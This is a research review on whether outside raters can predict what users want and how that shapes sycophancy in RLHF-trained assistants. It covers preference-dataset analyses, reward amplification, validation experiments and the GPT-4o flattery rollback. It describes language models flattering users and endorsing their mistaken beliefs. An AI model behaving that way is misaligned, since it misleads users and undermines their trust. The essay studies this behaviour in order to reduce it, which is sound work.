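In *Standing in Your Shoes*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave outside raters far more information about the users than the search annotators had, who knew little about them. Each of 16 users picked 15 films they had seen, rated them, and wrote a sentence explaining each rating. The users then rated a set of recommended films from 1 to 5. The outside raters read the 15 ratings and explanations, wrote a description of the user's taste, and guessed how the user had rated the recommended films.

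The outside raters guessed the exact rating 32.9% of the time and came within one point 77.8% of the time. When Lu and colleagues grouped the ratings into like (4 or 5) and dislike (3 or below), the outside raters were right 62.1% of the time. The researchers call this moderate accuracy and find it encouraging.

The outsiders' accuracy looks less impressive given the distribution of the users' ratings. Users gave a 4 to 31.4% of the films, so guessing "4" every time would have been exactly right almost as often as the outsiders were. Guessing "3" every time would have come within one point 76.2% of the time. The outsiders did show some knowledge of whether users liked or disliked a film, since they beat the roughly 50% agreement expected by chance. Their guesses also correlated with the users' ratings at 0.36, whereas guessing the same number every time would not predict which films a user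 prefers.

The outsiders overestimated the users' ratings slightly, with an average guess of 3.44 against an average rating of 3.37. They also used the ends of the scale less and made larger errors about films the user disliked. Cautious guessers behave this way because a middling guess is safe when they aren't sure what someone thinks. That guess will be too high for films the person hates and too low for films they love, so failing to predict dislike is, by itself, weak evidence that outsiders are optimistic about people.

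Individual errors mattered much less when Lu and colleagues compared whole systems. They ranked six recommendation programs by how much users liked the films each one suggested, then ranked them again using the outsiders' guesses. The two orderings were similar, with a Kendall's tau between 0.63 and 0.87 depending on the method (1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones). A company that only wants to know which of two assistants users prefer may only need mediocre raters. But this works when the raters' errors are unrelated to the differences between the assistants. If raters misjudge how much users like validation, and one assistant validates users more than the other, the error will favor the same assistant every time.

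### Conversations with chatbots

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) uses 314 conversations between users and the language models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Users described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and explored a topic, such as the piano, in the other half. They rated how much they liked each conversation from 1 to 5. Three outside raters then put themselves in the users' place and rated 96 of the conversations.

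The outsiders' average ratings correlated with the users' at only 0.14 for emotional conversations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 50 conversations, and at 0.35 for informational ones. The correlations were even lower, at −0.28 and 0.01, on whether the chatbot's style resembled the user's. This similarity mattered to the users, whose own sense of it was strongly related to how much they liked the conversation (0.75 and 0.67).

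Part of the trouble was noise. The outsiders' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (read much like kappa), was below 0.25 on every question. Noisy ratings can't correlate strongly with anything:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{outsiders}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{users}}}$$

If alpha were 0.25, averaging three outsiders would give a reliability of about 0.5. Even outsiders who understood the users perfectly, apart from this noise, would then correlate with them at about 0.71 at most. Adding raters would raise that limit but wouldn't make up for anything the outsiders failed to understand about the users.

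The published averages don't directly show whether outsiders overestimated or underestimated users' ratings, because they cover different sets of conversations. Users averaged 3.47 for emotional conversations and 3.96 for informational ones, while outsiders averaged 3.50 and 3.56. The users' averages cover all 314 conversations, but Numaya and colleagues chose the outsiders' conversations to include equal numbers at each level of the users' style ratings. This brought in more conversations with low style ratings, which users also tended to like less. A rough adjustment using the published correlations puts the users' averages on the chosen conversations nearer 3.2 for emotional conversations and 3.4 for informational ones. The outsiders' apparent underestimate for informational conversations then becomes a slight overestimate. Anyone with the dataset could calculate the actual averages.

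Two conversations in the paper show why outsiders might misjudge warmth in either direction. One user said she was about to make a big move, and the chatbot replied "That's exciting!" and asked how she felt. She gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders averaged 3.67. Another user described her husband's surprise party for her fiftieth birthday, and the chatbot replied enthusiastically. She rated its similarity to her own style 5, while the outsiders gave it 2.67. Numaya and colleagues suggest that she responded to the shared feeling while the outsiders noticed differences in formality. Each rating covers about 20 messages, so it is unclear how much the warm replies affected the scores.

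Model judges that know nothing about the user don't obviously do better. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 between these judges' scores and users' own ratings.

### Reading a writer's state of mind

A rater has to infer from a prompt whether the user is anxious, proud or in a hurry. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, compared outsiders' inferences about writers with the writers' own reports, using 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases. The writers had described their emotions, their interpretation of events, and whether they would buy again. Two outsiders read each review and rated the same things.

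Outsiders judged fairly well whether the experience had been pleasant or fair, and their guesses about what the writer intended to do next correlated with the writer's answers at 0.47. They were worst at judging how much the writer blamed circumstances. Yeo and Jaidka describe the overall match as moderate at most. A reader can usually tell that someone is unhappy with a purchase, but has more trouble telling why. For the same reason, a rater would more easily see that the novelist is nervous than whether she needs reassurance or a list of problems to fix.

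Specific emotions are harder for outsiders to identify. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' labels for their own posts with outsiders' labels across 27 emotions and "neutral". Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people in simulated customer-service chats labeled their own emotions, and their agreement with outside annotators averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha. Outsiders sometimes read messages as neutral when the customer had reported annoyance. Chu and colleagues' annotators missed the same kind of quiet dissatisfaction. The outsiders in the customer-service study also read desire into messages that customers had labeled neutral.

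### Why the percentages don't line up

The search and film studies both report about 33% exact agreement and 62% after merging grades, but this match is a coincidence, not evidence that outsiders have a fixed level of accuracy. Lu and colleagues merged five ratings into two groups, while Chu and colleagues merged the top two grades, leaving four groups. The same percentage is more impressive with four groups than with two if people spread their ratings evenly, but satisfied users don't. If 70% of users and 70% of annotators had independently chosen the top group, they would have agreed at least 49% of the time by chance.

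| Study | What outsiders judged | Result | What chance would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Satisfaction with a conversation, four groups | 62% agreement | Can't be worked out from the published figures |
| Lu and colleagues | Whether a user likes a film | 62% agreement | About 50% |
| Lu and colleagues | Exact rating of a film | 33% agreement | About 25% |
| Numaya and colleagues | How much the user liked a chatbot conversation | Correlations of 0.14 and 0.35 | 0 |
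| Yeo and Jaidka | What a reviewer intended to do next | Correlation of 0.47 | 0 |

Correlations don't convert into percentages either. Like the guesses about grocery purchases, they can't show whether outsiders overestimate anything. The 68% accuracy of patients' relatives isn't directly comparable with the other results, because most of those questions had two possible answers and concerned a hypothetical illness.

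The studies support a rough judgment that outsiders know something about how a user feels, though often not much, and that adding outsiders or having them confer helps only a little. Evidence about the direction of their errors is weaker. It leans towards outsiders somewhat overestimating people's satisfaction, subject to the reservations about ceilings and cautious guessing that apply to Chu and colleagues and to Lu and colleagues.

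### What a user's own rating can settle

All these comparisons treat the user as right. There is hardly an alternative when the question is whether the user was satisfied, but a rating is an imperfect record even of that. In one of the 33 conversations with large gaps, the user suggested the same improvements as the annotators and evidently thought the answers were poor, but still gave a high grade. Equally satisfied users can also give different ratings because some are more generous than others, so comparing two ratings from one user is safer than comparing a user's rating with an annotator's.

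A satisfaction rating also covers only the answer the user saw. A novelist who gives the admiring answer full marks may never have seen the one about page nine. Her rating doesn't show which of the two she would have chosen, and the suggestion about raters concerns that choice.

A user's rating is a poor measure of whether an answer is true, because people ask an assistant about things they don't know and often can't tell when it is wrong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that a user may also rate an answer highly because it agrees with her. If an outside rater gives a false but agreeable answer a low rating and the user gives it a high one, the outside rater has failed to predict the user's rating but may still be right about the answer.

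Ratings can also miss what an assistant is doing. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examined emotional support from chatbots with different personas. One behavior it studied was endorsing the person's own interpretation of their situation, a form of validation. Lay evaluators who were explicitly looking for this behavior spotted only 60% of the cases that two experts had both identified. They also rated the personas as about equally helpful and desirable. A company that saw only those ratings could reasonably conclude that the personas behaved alike, even if one of them was confirming people's worst interpretations of their friends and families.

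## What preference data and users' own ratings show about agreement

Several large datasets of people's choices between AI answers are public. In most of them, the chosen answers agree with the user slightly more than the rejected ones do, and people often cite this as proof that raters teach assistants to flatter. However, choices by people who wrote the prompts themselves can't show that raters lean towards validation when guessing what a stranger wants, because these people weren't guessing for a stranger.

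### Who chose for whom

Most of the public evidence comes from people who judged answers to their own prompts.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, part of a dataset called HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | The same visitors |
| PRISM | Participants in a study | The same participants |
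| UltraFeedback | Various existing sources | A language model |
| OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT | Mostly customers | Contractors |

Only OpenAI's comparisons in the table were clearly rated by human third parties, and OpenAI hasn't published them. Researchers have therefore looked for the effects of surrogates' mistakes mainly in data with few ratings from surrogates.

The Anthropic crowdworkers in the first row wrote the requests themselves, even if they cared little about the answers. Bai and colleagues had them ask for help with tasks of their own choosing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as choosing "as if they had written the requests", which makes them sound like third-party raters.

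### The regression on Anthropic's comparisons

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of that time and found that they gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a solution to a math problem when the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

To find out whether human choices encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same:

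$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so the features captured most of what anyone could predict.

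No single feature of an answer changed workers' chance of choosing it by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 points in a reward model's scores. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Workers also favored truthful answers.

These workers had written the prompts themselves, so the effect can't come from mistaken guesses about what an absent user wanted. They may have enjoyed agreement, or they may have held the belief in question and so thought the agreeing answer was correct. The feature also covers answers that match a worker's preferences without being sycophantic, as when she asks for a vegetarian recipe and picks the answer without chicken.

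Training on such choices had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly for high scores from the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of it increased and others decreased.

### Agreement that users deserve

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to separate flattery from agreement with users who are right. They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and judge whether the user's claim was valid. In a check of 299 examples, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

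The table gives their results for three collections. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out pairs in which the two answers were equally agreeable.

| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

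When one answer was more agreeable than the other, Anthropic's paid workers chose it as often as Chatbot Arena's unpaid visitors did. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries showed almost no preference for the more agreeable answer. This difference is only weak evidence that outsiders reward agreement less than users do. These annotators may not have written all the prompts they judged, but the collections also differ in their topics, models and instructions.

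Much of the tendency appears where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The collections differ sharply on mistaken claims about morals or relationships. There the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer won slightly more often. (Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, in which case chance alone could shift a margin by 13 points or so.)

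As the user's claim became more consequential, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. One untested explanation is that a Chatbot Arena visitor who is really quarreling with her sister may want support, while an HH-RLHF worker paid to invent a quarrel can judge the advice coolly. If so, HH-RLHF understates how much users reward validation when they care about the answer.

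Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the preference for answers that validate the user was stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. An outside rater could use this, because the tone of a prompt seems to be a clue to what its author will choose.

### Warmth in personal advice

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. It defines social sycophancy as excessively protecting the user's self-image, which an assistant can do without agreeing with any factual claim. Of the requests, 946 came from PRISM, 359 from conversations on the public site LMSYS and 99 from UltraFeedback. Only the PRISM requests, about two-thirds of the total, provide clearly first-person evidence.

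Preferred answers contained more emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without criticism) and more hedged, indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it. In the published version, *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng's group still concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences the group found across four datasets as statistically significant but small.

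These results could mean that people want a kind tone but don't mind having their assumptions questioned, so the novelist might like warm criticism best. But the finding about framing may reflect which answers raters had to choose from. In other tests in *Social Sycophancy*, AI models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies. If both answers in a pair accept it, the rater can't show she would have preferred a challenge.

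### How a small preference grows in training

A lead of 0.24 points sounds harmless, but training repeatedly favors answers with higher scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model agree with more false beliefs. In their idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by an amount that depends on its reward $r$:

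$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake scores $\Delta$ points more than every answer that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. If the model agreed 30% of the time at first, a lead of 0.24 points would have these effects:

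| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 83% |

These figures are invented, and real agreeing and correcting answers each receive a range of scores. When training optimizes weakly for reward, the outcome depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, but under strong optimization a few answers with extremely high scores can decide it.

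Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing that result. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction depends on the average of the log-odds, a measure that gives lopsided comparisons extra weight. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about

$$\frac{9 \times 0.41 - 4.60}{10} \approx -0.09$$

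A reward model that fitted these choices perfectly would score answers that correct the user higher, on average, than answers that agree. Raters' strong dislike of one kind of flattery can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, where correction scored higher on average.

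### Why users might flatter themselves more

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that a rater may favor an answer that agrees with the user because she shares the user's belief. Suppose 20% of people hold a misconception. Everyone who sincerely states it in a prompt holds it, but only about 20% of independent raters do, if they resemble the general public. Users who judge answers to their own prompts would therefore reward more false agreement than independent raters would, which goes against the suggestion about surrogates.

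The researchers haven't tested this conjecture. It concerns the rater's own beliefs, while the suggestion about surrogates concerns her beliefs about the user. Both could be right. An outside rater may see that a claim is false and still choose the answer that endorses it because she thinks the user will be happier.

Using outside raters as surrogates works best for questions of fact. A rater may know that a novelist has the wrong date for a battle, but has no comparable advantage in judging how much feedback the novelist wants on her prose.

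### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Preference ratings may also contribute less to sycophancy than people think. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, teaches a model to imitate example answers. After this stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

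Some of those increases were larger, such as Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on a test of whether models repeat a user's opinions. The results also depend on the preference data these models were trained on, which may not resemble the comparisons that large companies buy. Still, the results make it unlikely that raters' errors explain most sycophancy in every model.

These findings don't completely rule out surrogate error, because people who write example answers can be surrogates too. OpenAI's contractors wrote some of the examples for InstructGPT, and a contractor who thought customers wanted reassurance could have written reassuring answers. Yang and colleagues trace sycophancy to training stages and datasets, but not to what the example writers believed about users.

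### Advice about real quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three controlled experiments with 2,405 American participants, some of whom received validating answers and others critical ones. Two of the experiments had already appeared in their 2025 preprint, which describes the procedure in more detail.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant then read one reply that either endorsed or criticized the behavior.

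In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table shows how much the validating reply or chatbot changed the average rating, compared with the critical one. The first four rows use scales from 1 to 7, and trust is rated from 0 to 7.

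| Rating | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the source's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |

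Participants discussing their own quarrels rated validation higher and trusted its source more, but they became less willing to apologize or change their behavior. Because they weren't predicting anyone else's taste, training a chatbot on their ratings would push it towards validation even though no rater had misjudged what users want.

The experiments are weaker evidence that people prefer flattery to candor, because people may dislike condemnation more than they like flattery. The critical chatbot had instructions to find fault with users whether or not they deserved it, while a candid friend might fault both people in a dispute or agree with the user on only some points. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with a standard one and found that users enjoyed the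 sycophantic one less.

Each participant also saw only one kind of answer, so we can't tell from the higher ratings how many would have chosen the validating answer over the other kind if they had seen both, as preference raters do.

One pattern in the table gives at best tentative support to the suggestion about surrogates. Validation changed every rating more in the imagined conflicts than in the real ones, and someone imagining a stranger's conflict is in a position rather like an outside rater's. But participants in the imagined conflicts weren't asked to predict what the original poster would like. They also read a single reply about a clear case of bad behavior, while participants in the real conflicts had a long chat about a more ambiguous quarrel. The uncertainty ranges for answer quality overlap, and Cheng and colleagues report roughly the same percentage increase, about 9%, in the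 first imagined experiment and the live one.

### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into the same problem with millions of real users. It released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later, after people complained that it flattered them too much. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

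OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked helpful alone, but together they weakened the existing check on sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had also warned that the model's behavior seemed slightly off. But the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision.

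The clicks came from people judging answers to their own questions, so adding first-person ratings seems to have made the assistant more flattering. This fits research showing that targets of flattery fall for it more than onlookers do. But OpenAI's accounts don't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. People who click a thumb may also differ from those who don't, and a click on one answer doesn't compare it with a more candid alternative.

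### Liking an answer and standing by it

The people who complained about GPT-4o were also users. Perhaps they differed from those who had clicked thumbs-up, or some people may have enjoyed compliments at first and changed their minds after many more. A user's immediate preference is what she likes on first reading, while her considered preference is what she would endorse after she has had time to think and knows how the answer was produced and what resulted from it.

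Yang and colleagues cite research in which people's most common demand of AI in general was truthfulness. There is less evidence on whether people want candor about their own work or behavior, and no survey seems to have compared users' stated wish for candor with their later choices between a candid and a flattering answer.

People could sincerely want candor and still reward flattery because they don't recognize it. In the experiments on quarrels, participants called the validating chatbot "objective", "fair" and "honest" about as often as they did the critical one. A user who thinks an assessment is honest won't see a conflict between wanting candor and rating it highly.

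Whether surrogate raters favor validation too much or too little can depend on which of users' preferences they are meant to match. Suppose that 60 of 100 users pick the validating answer at once, only 40 would still pick it a month later, and outside raters pick it in 50 of the 100 cases. The raters then pick it too rarely to match users' immediate preferences but too often to match their considered ones.

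Considered preferences may not always favor candor. The novelist may conclude a month later that encouragement kept her writing, and that the advice about page nine would have made her quit. The experiments on quarrels also don't show that participants regretted the validation. The researchers treated a greater willingness to repair the relationship as the better outcome, but nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. At the end, the researchers told participants which kind of chatbot they had used, and could easily have tested whether they still approved of it by asking them to rate it again.

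### Ratings from people with no opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a stable preference. They start from a long line of survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers, apparently because they had no opinion but wanted to be cooperative. Other people form a preference only when asked, based on whatever they happen to notice at the time.

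A rater can also consistently judge something other than what the user wants. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. They may disagree about the novelist's chapter because they interpret the word differently, even if they agree about what she wants. Testing them again wouldn't reveal this, since both would give the same answers as before.

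Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters will reverse some close votes, so not all of the 18.6% should count as error. But they also found that the inconsistency was systematic, so adding raters wouldn't remove it.

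Random answers can hide a preference or create an apparent difference between groups, because they pull the observed share of validating choices towards 50%, as careless clicking does in Cai and Li's model. Suppose that, among people with a real preference, 60% of users and 60% of raters choose validation. If 10% of all users and 40% of all raters answer at random, researchers will see 59% among users and 56% among raters. Raters would seem to favour validation less than users do, but only because more of them don't care which response they choose.

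Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have real preferences between two concrete answers, especially when one is clearly better. Their criticism applies most to vague or value-laden comparisons, which include many of the cases where validation matters.

### A comparison that would settle it

To isolate surrogate error, researchers would have to show users and outside raters the same prompts and pairs of answers. They would need to ask several questions about each pair, because one question can't separate a rater's taste from her beliefs and her behavior at work.

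| Who answers | Question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which answer do you prefer? | Immediate preference |
| User, a month later | Which would you rather have received? | Something closer to considered preference |
| Outside rater | Which answer is better? | An ordinary third-party rating |
| Outside rater | Which would you want if this were your prompt? | The rater's own taste |
| Outside rater | Which did the user choose? | The rater's belief about the user |

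Comparing raters' predictions with users' choices would only show whether raters are wrong about users. Suppose users chose validation 50% of the time, and raters predicted 62% but chose it themselves in only 47% of their ordinary ratings. The raters would be overestimating how often users choose validation, but that mistake wouldn't affect the ratings used to train the assistant.

Every participant should write some prompts and judge other people's, so that the same people serve as users and raters. Otherwise a difference between the roles might only reflect differences between the people in them. Each rater should answer only one question about each pair, since people who have just stated their own taste may project it onto the user. Conditions should also be alike for both roles, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a change in a rater's state can bias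 the ratings.

Researchers should show raters some pairs of responses twice, so they can estimate how many raters choose at random and correct for it. Suppose a share $q$ of raters choose at random and the rest have a firm preference. The random raters repeat their choice half the time and the others always repeat it, so the share of repeated choices is $1 - q/2$. If raters repeated 80% of their choices, about 40% of them would be choosing at random.

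Such a study would need only about 1,600 independent judgments per question to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, if choices split roughly evenly. The researchers should also record whether each rater shares the belief stated in the prompt. If Shapira and colleagues are right, raters who don't share it should choose false agreement less often than the users do. Those raters might still overestimate how often the users choose it.

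## Trials of ways to make proxies more accurate

If a study like that showed that raters misjudge users, the next problem would be how to make them more accurate. Researchers have tried several remedies on couples, families, search raters and language models. Most made little difference, and the clearest gains came from getting answers from the people concerned.

### Imagining the other person, or asking them

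The easiest remedy is to tell raters to put themselves in the user's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described tests of understanding other people to 336 survey respondents, and about 68% predicted that people would do better if they tried to adopt the other person's perspective.

The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent gain in accuracy. The first 15 included judging emotions from faces and postures, spotting fake smiles and detecting lies. In the next nine, participants mostly predicted what a partner or a stranger would think of things such as films, jokes, art and opinion statements. The researchers told some participants to think hard about the other person's personality, background and tastes, and let others use any strategy they liked. Pooled across these nine experiments, the perspective takers did slightly worse on one measure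 of accuracy ($d = 0.16$) and about the same on two others.

The results for strangers are the most relevant to raters. Imagining the other person's position lowered the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.40 to 0.33 for films and from 0.16 to 0.07 for jokes, and raised it from 0.07 to 0.11 for opinions. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. This experiment added a group of predictors who could ask their partners questions.

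| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Correlation with the partner's answers | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 0.66 and 0.65 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

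Asking made a clear difference, but only on the statements the couple had discussed. The questionnaire's statements were unrelated, so an answer to one did not help predict the others. AI users' tastes may be more consistent. A novelist who wants blunt comments on chapter one probably wants them on chapter two.

The predictors had little idea how well they had done. Their confidence was about the same whatever they did before predicting, so a rater saying that an exercise helped would be poor evidence that it did.

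These results seem to conflict with Abi-Esber's fourth experiment, where imagining oneself in the receiver's position closed about 43% of the gap. Eyal and colleagues explain that such results are possible because, when everyone errs in the same direction, anything that pushes their guesses the other way makes them more accurate, even if they learn nothing about the other person. For example, if a coin has two heads, someone who keeps guessing tails will do better if persuaded to guess tails less often.

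One can separate the two kinds of improvement by splitting the average squared error:

$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

Suppose four users rate their wish for criticism at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and a rater guesses 5 for each of them. Her average error is −2. Her average squared error is 9, of which 4 comes from guessing too low on average and 5 from the differences among users. If an exercise raises all her guesses to 7, her average error disappears and her average squared error falls to 5. But she would still need information about each user to tell the one at 10 from the one at 4.

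Correcting raters' average estimate of what users want could help a lot if the assistant treats everyone alike, because it learns the average. It would help much less if the assistant should be blunt with some people and gentle with others. In either case, the company has to know which way its raters err before it tries to change their estimates. If raters already overestimate how much users want criticism, an exercise that raises their estimates would make them less accurate.

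### Giving surrogates information in advance

Hospitals try to help surrogates by having patients put their wishes in writing. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether this works with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. Each surrogate made 36 predictions about whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine illness scenarios.

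The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. Surrogates in the control group saw no directive. Those in the other four groups saw a directive the patient had completed, based on either illness scenarios or the patient's general values, with or without discussing it with the patient. None of the four combinations significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment.

Discussion made surrogates feel they understood the patient better and made people more comfortable, at least in pairs where the patient had not completed a directive before. These benefits may be worthwhile in themselves, but a hospital that judged the program by asking families whether it had helped would have wrongly concluded that it made surrogates more accurate.

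Some smaller studies are more encouraging. Clayton and colleagues list Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs, in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs by Matheis-Kraft, in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Discussion may not have caused the increase Sulmasy found, since families who talk about death may understand one another better anyway. Ditto's trial was much larger and assigned discussion at random, so it should carry more weight. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* also cites research in which information about the patient's prognosis, together with exercises to clarify the patient's values, did not make surrogates more accurate.

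Why did asking help the couples but not these surrogates? One possible reason is that the couples discussed the very statements they would be tested on, a few minutes before the test. A patient's statement that she values independence doesn't settle whether she would want a feeding tube after a stroke. (This explains the failure of the values form better than that of the scenario form, which was presumably closer to the questions.)

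The same distinction applies to what companies might show raters. A profile that lists honesty among a user's values is like a statement of general values, whereas a request the user types under a chapter, such as "Tell me if the opening is slow", shows the rater what the user wants from that response.

### Pooling several judges

Several relatives together might predict a patient's choices better than one alone. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, recruited 253 people from 64 families in Switzerland and randomly chose one member of each family to play the patient. The patient imagined eight states of health, each with three possible complications, and chose whether to accept treatment in each of the 24 cases. The relatives first predicted these choices separately, then discussed them and agreed on an answer. The researchers also calculated what a majority vote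 would have produced.

| Who decided | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A relative picked at random | 67% |
| The surrogate whom the patient had chosen | 68% |
| The surrogate whom the law would assign | 70% |
| The family, by discussion | 71% |
| The family, by vote | 72% |

The differences between the last four methods are too small to mean much. But pooling seemed to help in the eight scenarios where patients were most divided. In those, only the family discussions and votes were clearly better than chance at distinguishing patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't.

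Relatives' mistakes are often alike, which limits what averaging can do. Let $b$ be the lean that all judges share, $\sigma^2$ the variance of their remaining errors, and $\rho$ the correlation between one judge's remaining errors and another's. The average guess of $n$ judges then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, three judges reduce the second term by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Adding judges doesn't reduce the first term, $b^2$, at all. Discussion can't be relied on to remove that term either. In Chu's search study, discussion made annotators agree with one another more but hardly changed how often they matched the user.

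Frey and colleagues describe another way pooling can fail. If only the patient's wife knows what he wants and she doesn't tell the others, the couple's children can outvote her.

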